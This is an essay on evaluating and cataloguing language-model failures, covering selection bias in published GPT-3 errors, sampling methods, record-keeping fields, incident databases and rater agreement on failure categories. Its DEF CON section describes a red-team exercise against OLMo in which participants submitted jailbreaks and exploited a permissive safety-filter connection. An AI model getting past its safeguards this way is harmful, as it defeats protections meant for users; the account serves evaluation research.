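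Alexander was probably right that GPT-3 had improved, though his six prompts were a poor way to show it. Davis and Marcus had the better method but understated the improvement by pooling the settings. Some doubt remains, because Summers-Stay had also adjusted two other settings that affect word choice, and some prompts are near-copies of each other, which makes the changes less independent than the calculation assumes. The tests also don't show how the newer version would have done at temperature 0, where the older one did best.

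In 2023, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's article correctly. The post again covered only prompts that earlier models had failed, so it couldn't have detected any decline. The result is very unlikely to be luck, because even a model with a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all 15 right only about once in 33,000 attempts. Either GPT-4 was much better at such questions than earlier models, or it had been trained on these ones.

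### What each way of choosing allows

The 2020 list came from adversarial search, in which people look for inputs that make a model fail. Collections built in other ways support different claims.

| How someone chooses the examples | What the collection can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience: whatever people happen to notice or post | These failures can happen | How often they happen, and which kinds nobody noticed |
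| Adversarial search: looking for inputs that cause failure | How easily a given method of search finds failures | How often people who aren't searching will meet them |
| Stratified sample: a set number from each model, task or group | The range of failures, and how they differ between groups | How common they are overall, unless the size of each group is known |
| Random sample from real use | The failure rate for those users in that period | Failures too rare to appear in the sample, and the rate among other users |

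A failure rate from an adversarial search depends on the searcher as well as the model. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics (2026)* describes an automated search for prompt rewordings that make language models fail. Models failed on 12.6% of the rewordings in the search's initial selection, and on 20.0% after three more rounds. They failed on 2.5% of a comparison group of rewordings that looked low-risk. None of these figures is the failure rate for an ordinary user's wording.

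The size of a collection built by searching for failures can be even less informative. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs (2025)* set a target of 50 questions for each model and each attribute, such as race or religion. The search usually continued until it reached the target, so a model that rarely showed bias could end up with as many questions as one that often did. The amount of searching is therefore more informative about a model than the number of questions found. With GPT-4.1-mini, the search sometimes reached its limit of 20 rounds before it found 50 questions.

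Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to succeed. Two experienced people would probably find failures in a day whether a model was wrong 1% or 30% of the time, so the result could hardly have shown which kind of model GPT-4 was. Marcus acknowledged that they might find "fewer absolute howlers per attempt" than with GPT-3. A bet on that rate would have been more informative, but someone would have had to count the attempts.

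Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He took this as a sign that GPT-3 wasn't so different from a young human mind. The comparison favoured the child, because Marcus and Davis had chosen questions that were hard for language models, and nobody had looked for questions that this child got wrong.

Adversarial selection is less misleading when the selectors record how many examples they discard, because readers can then estimate its effect. To build a test for models that handle images as well as text, *ARCH-B (2026)* tried 2,200 candidate questions on four models and kept for human review the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. The models' average score on those questions was about 36%. At least three models answered each of the other 1,187 questions correctly, so the average on the full set must have been between 57%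 and 71%. Selection alone therefore lowered the score by at least 20 points. Nobody can do this calculation for the prompts that Marcus and Davis tried on AI Dungeon.

A stratified sample avoids the bias towards failures, but its totals need careful interpretation. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) studied how well language models write configuration files for continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests software whenever a programmer changes it. He gave 3,363 descriptions from official documentation to 16 models, which produced 53,808 files. He then drew a random sample of 385 files, roughly the same number from each model, and examined them by hand. He judged 41% usable, 32% partly usable and 27% unusable. The most common problem was misreading the task, followed by leaving something out.

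Each model wrote the same number of files, so a sample balanced in this way resembles the full collection fairly closely. Ghaleb is therefore stricter than necessary in warning that the sample shows the range of failures and not their frequency in that collection. The sample can't show how frequent the failures are in real use, because programmers don't use the 16 models equally often, and what they ask for may not resemble a page of documentation. For example, 2.3% of the sampled files were empty, repetitive or not configuration files, and nearly all of these came from CodeLlama, a family of older models, so programmers who never use CodeLlama would hardly ever see that failure.

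Someone who knew each model's share of requests could correct for this. If model A fails 5% of the time and model B fails 40% of the time, a balanced sample has an overall failure rate of 22.5%. But if 90% of requests go to model A, users experience a rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%.

Ghaleb's second sample shows that changing how examples are selected can narrow the claim they support. He took 86 cases from the 852 descriptions, choosing those where the models' scores differed most. The low-scoring models had truly failed in only 18 of them. The scoring method caused most of the other low scores. It compared each file with a short extract from the documentation, so models that wrote a complete file lost marks. The result is a good reason to distrust extreme differences in score on this test, but it doesn't measure the failure rate on ordinary descriptions, and Ghaleb doesn't claim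 that it does.

Only a random sample from real use gives a direct estimate of how often users encounter a failure. Outsiders can rarely draw one, because the companies that run the models hold the records of what people ask. Even a company with such a sample needs people to search deliberately for failures too rare to appear in it.

### How entries expire

A catalogue entry remains good evidence about the model that produced it, but there are several reasons it can stop working as a test of later models.

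Publishing an example may put it into the text that later models learn from. Marcus raised this possibility about his own prompts in 2022, and it came up again when GPT-4 answered all 15. One commenter on the LessWrong post strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's questions. Another doubted that scraped web text alone would help much, since the posts about those prompts mostly repeat GPT-3's wrong answers. A third reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Alexander had done the same kind of check in 2022, trying a similar question alongside each original, and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand.

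These checks make it less likely that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, but a couple of rewordings can't rule it out. Outsiders couldn't search the training data for the prompts, because OpenAI kept that data secret for GPT-4 too, as Marcus complained.

*Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes how the developers of a model that searches the web filtered their questions. They dropped any that a model could answer without searching, because it might have memorised the answers. They also blocked web pages that showed a question together with its answer, since a model could otherwise find the answer during the test even if it had never seen the question in training. Anyone who tries an old catalogue entry on a chatbot with web access runs the same risk, because the catalogue may appear in the search results.

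A developer can also patch a particular failure, as OpenAI did with the prompt about good scientists, without fixing the weakness behind it. Patches are hard to recognise from outside, because if a chatbot gives a silly answer one day and a sensible one the next, the developer may have changed something or the model's answers may vary by chance. Repeating the question several times each day would help to distinguish the two.

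One simple reason a later test can give a different result is that companies replace their models. In February 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median income, and it left out several states. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that he had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The post reported that o1, a newer model available for $20 a month, included all 50 states when given the same request. Marcus's example was still fair evidence of what free users were getting.

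### Logging attempts and holding back variants

A collector can prevent much of this trouble by logging every attempt, including the successes. The log supplies the number that was missing from the 2020 tests, and keeping it takes little effort when a computer is already running the prompts. Partial disclosure also helps. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) called his list "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned about ten successes he had left out, all with one story about two children, so readers can at least tell that GPT-3 often coped with that story.

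The collector should also log the reason for dropping anything. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem (2026)* gives a good example. It kept a family of problems only if models failed at least two of three trial problems and the failures met a further condition on how bad they were. Its record names the families that passed, and one that was dropped because the model Sonnet 5 solved it. Marcus and Davis applied much the same filter with AI Dungeon, but the 2026 paper lets readers see what the filter removed. The paper accordingly limits its results to the five families it tested.

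Even a filter that seems routine can change the result. *Selecting or Solving? (2026)* examined a model that judged answers to multiple-choice questions about videos. One analysis kept only the responses that contained a particular answer marker, which removed between 22% and 63% of them. This hid the judge's bias concerning option A, because the responses that showed it were the ones removed. Option A was correct about equally often in the kept and removed responses, so the questions themselves didn't explain the difference.

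Collectors should also keep some variants of each prompt unpublished. A variant asks for the same reasoning with different details, such as apple juice with a spoonful of pear juice in place of cranberry and grape. The collector could write ten variants, check that the current model fails them about equally often, and publish five chosen at random. A later model that passes only the published five has probably learned the examples or been patched, while one that passes all ten has probably improved at that kind of question. Ten variants of a single prompt are too few to show a modest difference, so a collector would want to pool results over many prompts.

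Testing an unpublished variant on a company's chatbot sends it to that company, so the collector needs to write new variants from time to time. It also helps to run the old model again alongside the new one, for as long as the company keeps the old one available. If the old model now passes a fifth of the prompts it once failed, the new model must pass more than a fifth of them to count as an improvement.

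## Recording a failure so that others can check it

Someone asks a chatbot how many Fridays there are in October 2027, gets the answer "four" and posts a screenshot. Anyone with a calendar can see that the right answer is five. But the screenshot doesn't show which version of the model answered, how often it gets the question right, or what the user had told it beforehand. To check the failure, other people need a fuller record, like the one in this table. (Larkspur and its results are imaginary.)

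| Field | Example entry | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Larkspur 2, build of 14 September 2026 | Blaming a different model with the same brand name |
| Date and time | 3 November 2026, 14:05 to 14:40 UTC | Overlooking an update or patch |
| Interface | The company's API, the channel through which programs send prompts | Blaming the model for something the company's app added |
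| System prompt and tools | No system prompt, web search, calculator or memory | Overlooking hidden instructions or a faulty tool |
| Temperature and other settings | Temperature 0.7; answers limited to 200 tokens | Comparing runs that differ in randomness or length |
| Full transcript | All 40 conversations, each with only the question "How many Fridays are there in October 2027?" and the reply | Misquoting the prompt, or omitting an earlier message that explains the answer |
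| Attempts and failures | 40 attempts, a number chosen in advance: 33 replies said five, 6 said four, 1 broke off | Taking an occasional failure for a constant one |
| Right answer and its source | Five (1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 October), from a printed calendar | Recording a correct answer as a failure |
| How the tester found it | Asked 25 date questions once each on 2 November; only this one failed | Treating a hand-picked question as typical |
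| Who judged it | The tester, and a colleague who marked all 40 replies separately and agreed | Relying on one person who hoped to find a failure |

The record shows that Larkspur gave a wrong answer in 6 of 40 attempts, or 15%, on a question the tester chose because Larkspur had already failed it once. The 40 attempts exclude that first failure because counting it would inflate the rate, slightly in this case but more when there are fewer attempts. Someone who sees a failure, asks three more times and gets three right answers should report no failures in three repeats rather than one in four.

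The screenshot would have left out the 33 correct replies and the 24 other questions that Larkspur got right. It could also have made a correct answer look like a failure. Suppose the user had first said that she was planning shifts for an office in Ankara and wanted to count only working days. Friday 29 October 2027 is a public holiday in Turkey, so "four" would be right, but a screenshot that began with her next message would leave out the information needed to see that.

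A screenshot may also be fake, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking the picture. A link to the conversation on the company's website is harder to forge, but it may stop working, so the collector should save the text as well. Copying the text is safer than retyping it, because losing one word can change the question, as it did in Marcus and Davis's question about the first US President.

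### Details that can change the answer

A model's name is rarely enough to identify what someone tested. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. An API often returns a dated version name, but an app may show only the brand. If so, the contributor can record the displayed name, the date, and whether the account is free or paid. These details may help someone else work out the version later.

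The interface matters because an app usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The app may also let the model search the web or remember earlier conversations. Users often can't see these additions, so the entry for this field may have to be "unknown". Recording that is still useful because readers then know that a test through the API may give a different result.

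People who run an open model on their own computers need to record their software too. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 5,302 reports that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had posted on GitHub, and confirmed 705 as failures. They traced 46% of these failures to the software and hardware around the model and 25% to the user's own configuration. Most were crashes, which are easy to distinguish from wrong answers. But in about a third, the program ran and did the wrong thing, and these cases often pointed to faults in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If a catalogue recorded only "Qwen" for such an error, readers would blame the model.

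### What existing forms ask for

Marcus and Davis's 2023 corpus required little more than the model's name and the text or a screenshot of the error. According to Marcus, contributors could also add a category, a link and comments. The form had no field for the date, the settings, the number of attempts or the source of the right answer. Marcus and Davis hoped readers would test for themselves how replicable the errors were, but those readers would have had to guess the original test conditions.

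Sean McGregor, who led the AI Incident Database, asked in a comment on the announcement whether his project could copy suitable examples. His database collects publicly reported cases in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm, and it uses a different kind of evidence. Submitters are asked for a source, such as a news article or court filing, with its address, title, author, full text, and dates of publication and download, but not for prompts, settings or attempts. Editors then write a summary of about 500 characters and name the system, its developer, the organisation or person using it, and those harmed.

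This format suits the database's purpose. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting and have no consequences. An invented court ruling qualifies once a lawyer files it, but usually not if the lawyer spots it in a draft. Larkspur's miscount wouldn't qualify unless it had harmed someone or nearly done so. People who collect chatbot errors could still follow the guide's rules about saving the complete source without rewording it and not relying on screenshots "with no recoverable provenance".

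Governments have also begun to agree on a format. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version, the date and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, and there is no field for the number of attempts.

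It would be unreasonable to demand all of this from everyone who reports harm. If an automated system wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person can't know the system's version or rerun the decision. But someone testing a chatbot can usually repeat the test. Perset and colleagues allow other bodies to make more of the fields mandatory, so a catalogue of chatbot errors could adopt the OECD's format and require the version, the date and the steps to reproduce the error.

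The formats are currently hard to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and found only six compatible fields. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common set of fields that includes the incident's causes. In a catalogue of chatbot errors, the cause would usually be a guess, so the form should have separate fields for the cause and for what the contributor saw.

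### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas tried to produce evidence of a higher standard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

Participants had to show that OLMo behaved in a way that its documentation ruled out, so a single bad answer did not count as a flaw. The organisers had deliberately filled that documentation with claims too ambitious for any model to meet. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety, judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation.

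Each report combined a set of prompts and outputs with a written argument. The organisers' software also logged every prompt and output during the event, so participants couldn't show the panel only the failures. The panel checked some reports against the data, which it could not have done with screenshots, and found several whose arguments didn't match.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic one. The difference matters when documentation describes a system as right most of the time. If a developer says that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, one request that gets through doesn't contradict the claim. A participant would need to find a kind of request that gets through much more often than 5% of the time.

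Participants found this standard frustrating, so during the first day the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. By the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, annoyed first by the refusals and then by the new rule, went on to win two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

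Some of the problems were in parts of the set-up that participants couldn't see. OLMo worked with a second model, WildGuard, which was meant to block harmful requests. While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the two models in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, rather than refusing outright. A report that named only "OLMo" would have attributed to the model a weakness that came partly from this connection.

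A policy researcher taking part showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Its model card (the document describing its purpose and performance) could be read as supporting that use. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice. Another of the institute's documents already ruled it out, but the organisers hadn't shown it to participants. When a record treats an output as a failure because it breaks a published promise, the entry for the right answer should therefore name the document containing the promise and give its date.

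Participants also had no way to mark each output on the forms as, say, safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. McGregor and his co-authors call adding such labels the most powerful improvement the organisers could make. The panel would still have had hard decisions to make, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on the user's intentions or on local law and custom.

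### Case reports in medicine

Doctors have published accounts of single patients for centuries, and these often leave out similar details. Richason, Paulson and colleagues (2009), in *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature*, checked 85 reports from four journals. Nearly all gave the patient's age and sex, but only 30% covered the patient's other medicines and 27% discussed other explanations for the recovery. Only two gave the number of other patients who had received the same treatment. In one report, a patient's persistent hiccups stopped after a Heimlich manoeuvre, the abdominal thrusts used for choking. Readers couldn't tell whether the doctors had tried this on one patient or on fifty.

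In 2013 a group of doctors, researchers and editors published CARE, a 13-item checklist for medical case reports. According to *CARE 2013 Explanations and Elaborations*, by Riley, Barber and colleagues, a report should include a timeline, the tests, the other diagnoses the doctors considered, the doses, any changes in treatment and the reasons for them, the outcome, and any adverse events. Authors should also explain their reasoning about cause and effect, include the patient's own account where possible, and obtain consent.

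Failure catalogues could usefully copy the item on other diagnoses. A contributor reporting the miscounted Fridays could write that the model may have counted badly, started the month on the wrong weekday or misread the question, and say which of these the transcript rules out. A reply that lists the dates as 1, 8, 15 and 22 October would show that the model started the month on the right weekday but stopped too early.

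However, none of CARE's 13 items covers how many other patients received the same treatment, the detail that Richason and her co-authors found missing most often. Authors can complete the checklist and still leave readers unable to tell whether a treatment works reliably or succeeded by luck. In a failure catalogue, the equivalent detail is the number of attempts.

Even a perfect case report has limits. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, conclude that case reports can't give the rate of a disease or side effect, prove a cause, or show that a finding applies to patients in general. *Evidence for the Efficacy and Safety of Tigecycline*, a review of an antibiotic for premature babies with pneumonia, includes a case report that met all eight items on a quality checklist. The review still rated it at high risk of bias on whether the drug worked, because it covered one baby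 and had no comparison group.

Doctors still value case reports as early warnings. The first published medical concern about birth defects from the drug thalidomide was a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961. The letter could not prove that the drug was responsible, but it gave other doctors something to look for and researchers something to test. (The manufacturer had announced two weeks earlier that it would withdraw the drug.)

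Medical case reports and failure catalogues are selective in opposite directions. Nissen and Wynn cite a study of 435 dental case reports, 99% of which described a success. This doesn't mean that dental treatment works 99% of the time. Better documentation makes each entry in either kind of collection easier to check, but it doesn't remove the selection.

### The cost of a long form

A form with ten fields will discourage some people from contributing. The remaining contributors are likely to be experienced testers, so the catalogue may lose the odd questions from ordinary users that made the 2023 corpus valuable. Long entries also take work to check. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each DEF CON report to a small peer review, and they needed something like a help desk to explain what a good report looked like. *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports* describes the same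 problem for the creators of CARE, who tried to balance adequate detail against the brevity that makes case reports appealing.

Software can do much of the recording. At DEF CON, most of the reports that the panel eventually accepted came through a simple web page where participants typed their prompts and the system kept the log. The organisers had intended the page only as a warm-up for a more technical method. A catalogue could offer a similar page that sends a prompt to a model 20 times and automatically records the version, date, settings and replies. The contributor would only have to supply the right answer and say how the question came up. Running the prompts would cost money. The page also couldn't reproduce what happened inside a company's own app, so the catalogue would still need a form for reporting failures there.

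A catalogue's submission form should require the details that nobody else can recover later, such as how many times the contributor asked, what came earlier in the conversation, and whether the question was the first one tried or the fiftieth. A missing source for the right answer is easy to repair, because anyone can look up the number of Fridays in October 2027 in ten years' time. The form should also accept "I asked once" and "I don't know", because a contributor who has to enter a number may invent one.

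Full transcripts can also expose private information, since people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families. CARE deals with the equivalent problem by asking for the patient's consent. A catalogue could let contributors remove private passages as long as they mark each cut, so that readers know where something relevant might be missing.

A catalogue can also accept entries at two levels, as the DEF CON panel did with its two prizes. A short entry, with the text, the date and the name on the screen, would be a lead for others to follow up. A full entry would let another person repeat the failure. The catalogue would need to label the two levels and limit near-identical short entries, since the panel's experience suggests that these can quickly swamp the rest.

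## Sorting failures into categories

A good record lets other people check a single failure, but finding the most common kind of failure in a catalogue of hundreds requires sorting the entries. Ghaleb, for example, reported that misreading the task was the most common problem in his sample of configuration files. Such a finding depends partly on the models and partly on the categories, the rule for choosing between them, and the person or program applying the rule.

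A collector could file Larkspur's answer that October 2027 has four Fridays under arithmetic, because the model miscounted, or under factual errors, because the answer is false. If the reply listed only four of the five dates, it could also be filed as incomplete. The choice would change the catalogue's totals, even though the transcript is the same. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the failures that people observe, the categories that researchers devise for them, and the underlying failure modes, which nobody can measure directly. The categories are at best a rough guide to the underlying modes, and their number depends on how finely researchers divide the failures.

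### When a failure fits two categories

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure how often models commit an error called Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, a model might note that a price changes halfway through the month but still apply the old price to the whole month.

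Twelve models answered school-level maths word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 graded records, 1,546 of them wrong answers. One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 5, also served as the inspector. It received the question, the reference answer and each model's reply, decided whether the answer was right, and looked for a quotation showing each of three kinds of failure. Besides Collapse, these were Reasoning Drift, where the early steps are right but a later mistake spreads through the rest, and Format Instability, where the reply breaks a required layout. Failures with no evidence of any of the three went into a leftover category.

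A simple program then assigned each failure to the first category that fit, starting with Collapse. By this method, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

However, 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty tested for Drift first, without changing any of the inspector's verdicts, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible orders of the three tests, Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, and Drift for between 14.9% and 64.7%. Each was the most common category in three of the six orders.

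Collapse's share of failures ranges from 26.4%, counting only failures with evidence of Collapse and nothing else, to 76.4%, counting every failure with some evidence of it. Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the same 76.4% as the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse. The new description allows a failure to have evidence of more than one category, which matters because 64.7% of failures had evidence of Drift.

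The order can also reverse a comparison between models. This table gives the share of two models' failures that the program would label as Collapse (the 18% follows from Beesetty's other figures):

| Category tested first | Neural-Chat-7b | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 90.2% | 62.5% |
| Drift | About 18% | 51.6% |

Neural-Chat-7b, which got fewer than 1% of its answers right, looks much more prone to Collapse than Claude Sonnet 5 in the first row and much less prone in the second. The reversal happens because 72.3% of Neural-Chat's failures had evidence for several categories, compared with 10.9% of Sonnet's. Overlap was generally greater among the weaker models, so a single label is less informative about their failures.

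Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort failures in a similar way in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, a study of models that use software tools. They put each failed attempt under the first of seven failure modes whose rule applies. The first mode is "livelock", which means reaching the limit on the number of turns. A model that keeps calling a non-existent tool until it runs out of turns is therefore labelled as livelock, though it also fits a later mode, "rejected and stuck". To check the labels, the researchers had three other models sort 150 of the failures without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic label matched the majority's choice in 77% of the cases that allowed a comparison. For this reason, Liu and colleagues use the modes only to compare overall patterns, not to interpret individual failures.

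Another option is to allow several labels per failure, as *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, does. It reports each category's share of all the labels. A run with two labels counts twice, so these are not shares of failed runs. In Beesetty's data, where failures had about one and a half labels each on average, Collapse would make up about 51% of the labels. The same verdicts can therefore correctly give 26%, 51% or 76%, depending on what is being measured.

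### Cohen's kappa

Beesetty also tested whether people would agree with the inspector's verdicts. Native speakers of the eleven languages, one for each, read 179 transcripts. They judged whether the final answer was right and, if it wasn't, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They saw neither the name of the category nor the inspector's verdict. They judged 142 answers to be wrong, and on these their labels compare with the inspector's as follows:

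| | Human: Collapse | Human: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Inspector: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 transcripts, or 50.7%. But raters can agree by luck. Two people who each called a random 90% of failures Collapse, without reading any of them, would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

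κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each used the labels as often as they really did, but at random. The inspector chose Collapse 66.2% of the time and the humans 36.6%. By chance, both would choose it in 0.662 × 0.366, or about 24.2%, of cases. Both would reject it in 0.338 × 0.634, or about 21.4%. Before rounding, these add up to 45.67%, so

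κ = (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) ≈ 0.093

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The words some researchers attach to ranges of kappa, such as "substantial", are only conventions. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other. That doesn't explain the low kappa here, because raw agreement was also low and two measures designed to handle uneven labels were both below 0.02.

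The humans and the inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were right (kappa = 0.932), disagreeing on only four transcripts, all because of text that had been cut short. They hardly agreed at all on which of the wrong answers were cases of Collapse.

### The same model with different instructions

Either the category was too vague to apply consistently, or the inspector was applying it differently from other raters. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 transcripts. These reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the remaining 121, the two rounds of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659 (95% confidence interval 0.514 to 0.785). Neither round's kappa with the inspector exceeded 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem was the inspector's labelling.

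Beesetty then gave the same inspector model the exact instructions the humans had received. It marked some transcripts as unclear, which left 106 to compare. On these, its agreement with the second human round rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

The inspector's original instructions differed from the humans' in four ways. They counted details the model had "noticed or invented", but the humans' definition covered only noticing. They told the inspector to search for evidence of every kind of failure, which may encourage a rater to find some. They gave no example of Collapse, and told the inspector to judge against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

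The comparison is strong evidence that instructions can matter more than the choice of rater, because the model and the transcripts stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the new labels are right, because both human rounds and the re-instructed inspector worked from the same example and may all have learned the same narrow reading of the category. Leaving out the unclear cases also raises agreement. If every case that the second reviewers called unclear had counted as Collapse, agreement between the two human rounds would have been 0.467.

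Agreement between two models can't replace a comparison with people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working from the original instructions, had an agreement of 0.348 with the inspector but no more than 0.090 with either human round. In *CangjieBench* (2026), two models sorted failed programs in Cangjie, a little-used programming language, into seven categories, and their agreement was 0.989 and 0.981 on two sets of tasks. Some of those errors, such as syntax borrowed from another language, are easy to see. The percentages in each category evidently don't depend on which of the two models sorted the programs, but people might still sort them differently.

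Agreement between people doesn't show that a model applies their categories correctly either. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) examines how storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory affects its reasoning. Two people sorted 300 outputs into six categories with an agreement score of 0.906, but a model sorted the full set of 30,000. When a second model checked 600, the two models agreed on 71.3% overall but on none of the 36 cases of "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning.

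Yet one of the paper's main findings is that the heaviest compression cut Snowballing from 15.8% of one model's wrong answers to almost none. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that Snowballing is less certain than the other categories. The finding may reflect a real change in the model's errors, but the agreement between the two people is little help in deciding whether it does.

### A translation error that looked like a model failure

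Across the 142 transcripts, the inspector found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first human reviewers did. Beesetty looked for the transcripts responsible for the difference, rather than reporting a general bias in the inspector, and found that many came from two versions of one problem about puppies.

In seven of the nine translations of this problem, each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies with spots, so all 702 of his puppies count as spotted and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so their text supports an answer of 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the twelve models gave the expected answer in either language.

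The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts in the human sample as Collapse, because the models seemed to have left out the puppies' spots. Human reviewers found Collapse in 4 of the 32 in one round and 8 in the other. One reviewer explained, without being asked, that the model had counted Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention their spots. Most of the models had correctly answered the question they were given.

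The humans had still marked these answers as wrong, because they too had the faulty reference answer. The near-perfect agreement on correctness therefore shows only that everyone applied the same answer key.

Without the puppy problem, the inspector found Collapse in 56.5% of cases and the humans found it in 48.2%, a ratio of 1.17, but kappa was only 0.180. They often disagreed about which transcripts showed Collapse despite reporting similar totals, so similar totals are poor evidence that two raters mean the same thing by a category.

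The missing words don't fully explain the puppy problem. In the languages with sound translations, the inspector still found Collapse in 76% of the transcripts, while the humans found it in 28%. Most of these transcripts were in Telugu, which Beesetty had reviewed personally, so it's hard to say what caused the gap.

Beesetty also looked for errors by comparing the numbers in different translations of each problem, which takes little effort. One Chinese translation said that every apartment in five complexes was vacant, instead of eight in each, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. The method missed the error in the puppy problem because the missing words contained no number. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in the test.

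### Four checks, and the limits of the study

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares models by their kinds of failure:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the most common category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label an independent sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample covering six languages showed almost no difference between the inspector's total and the humans', because the first reviews to come back were for languages in which the models did best.
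4. If one rater finds a category much more often than another, look for the items responsible before reporting a general bias.

The first two checks need no new data if the sorter kept the evidence for every category. The third takes the most work and needs more than one human rater per item. Without the second round, Beesetty would have concluded that the category itself was unusable.

The study has one author, who invented the category it tests. Its twelve models are a convenience sample, and they answered only 22 problems, built from eight templates. Each language had one reviewer per round, so reviewers could account for differences between languages. The inspector graded 195 of its own answers, and it was the only model for which Collapse remained the most common category when Drift came first. Its own failures may have been unusually clear, or it may have judged them differently from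 other models' failures.

These limits affect some results more than others. The effect of the order comes directly from the inspector's verdicts on all 1,546 failures, so it doesn't depend on the small human sample. But the range of 50 percentage points is specific to this set of categories, and a set with less overlap would have a narrower range.

### Disputes over what counts as a failure

People can also disagree about whether an output belongs in a catalogue at all. In their 2020 tests of GPT-3, Marcus and Davis called a continuation a success if it was "reasonable" and a failure if it was "clearly unreasonable". Many of their prompts were the beginnings of stories, and this standard is harder to apply to a story than to a sum with one right answer.

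In one prompt, you order cold tomato soup, have no spoon and try to drink it with your eyeglasses. GPT-3's continuation was that this doesn't work and you have to ask your neighbor to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis graded this a failure because "No one in a restaurant asks their neighbor to share a spoon." The critic who had raised the problem of unrecorded successes replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and that GPT-3 had continued the prompt's surreal scene in the same spirit.

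In one version of the cranberry juice story, you stop drinking when you see the look on your brother's face. Marcus and Davis graded this a failure too, because the brother had no reason to look concerned. The critic objected that the story might go on to give a reason.

Like the fatal cranberry juice prompt, these prompts didn't ask for a realistic ending, so the critic's reading is at least as fair as the graders'. But that reading doesn't justify every continuation. When GPT-3 suggested drying rain-soaked flour with a fan, Marcus and Davis could point out that such flour has to be thrown out, and no later twist in the story would make it good to bake with.

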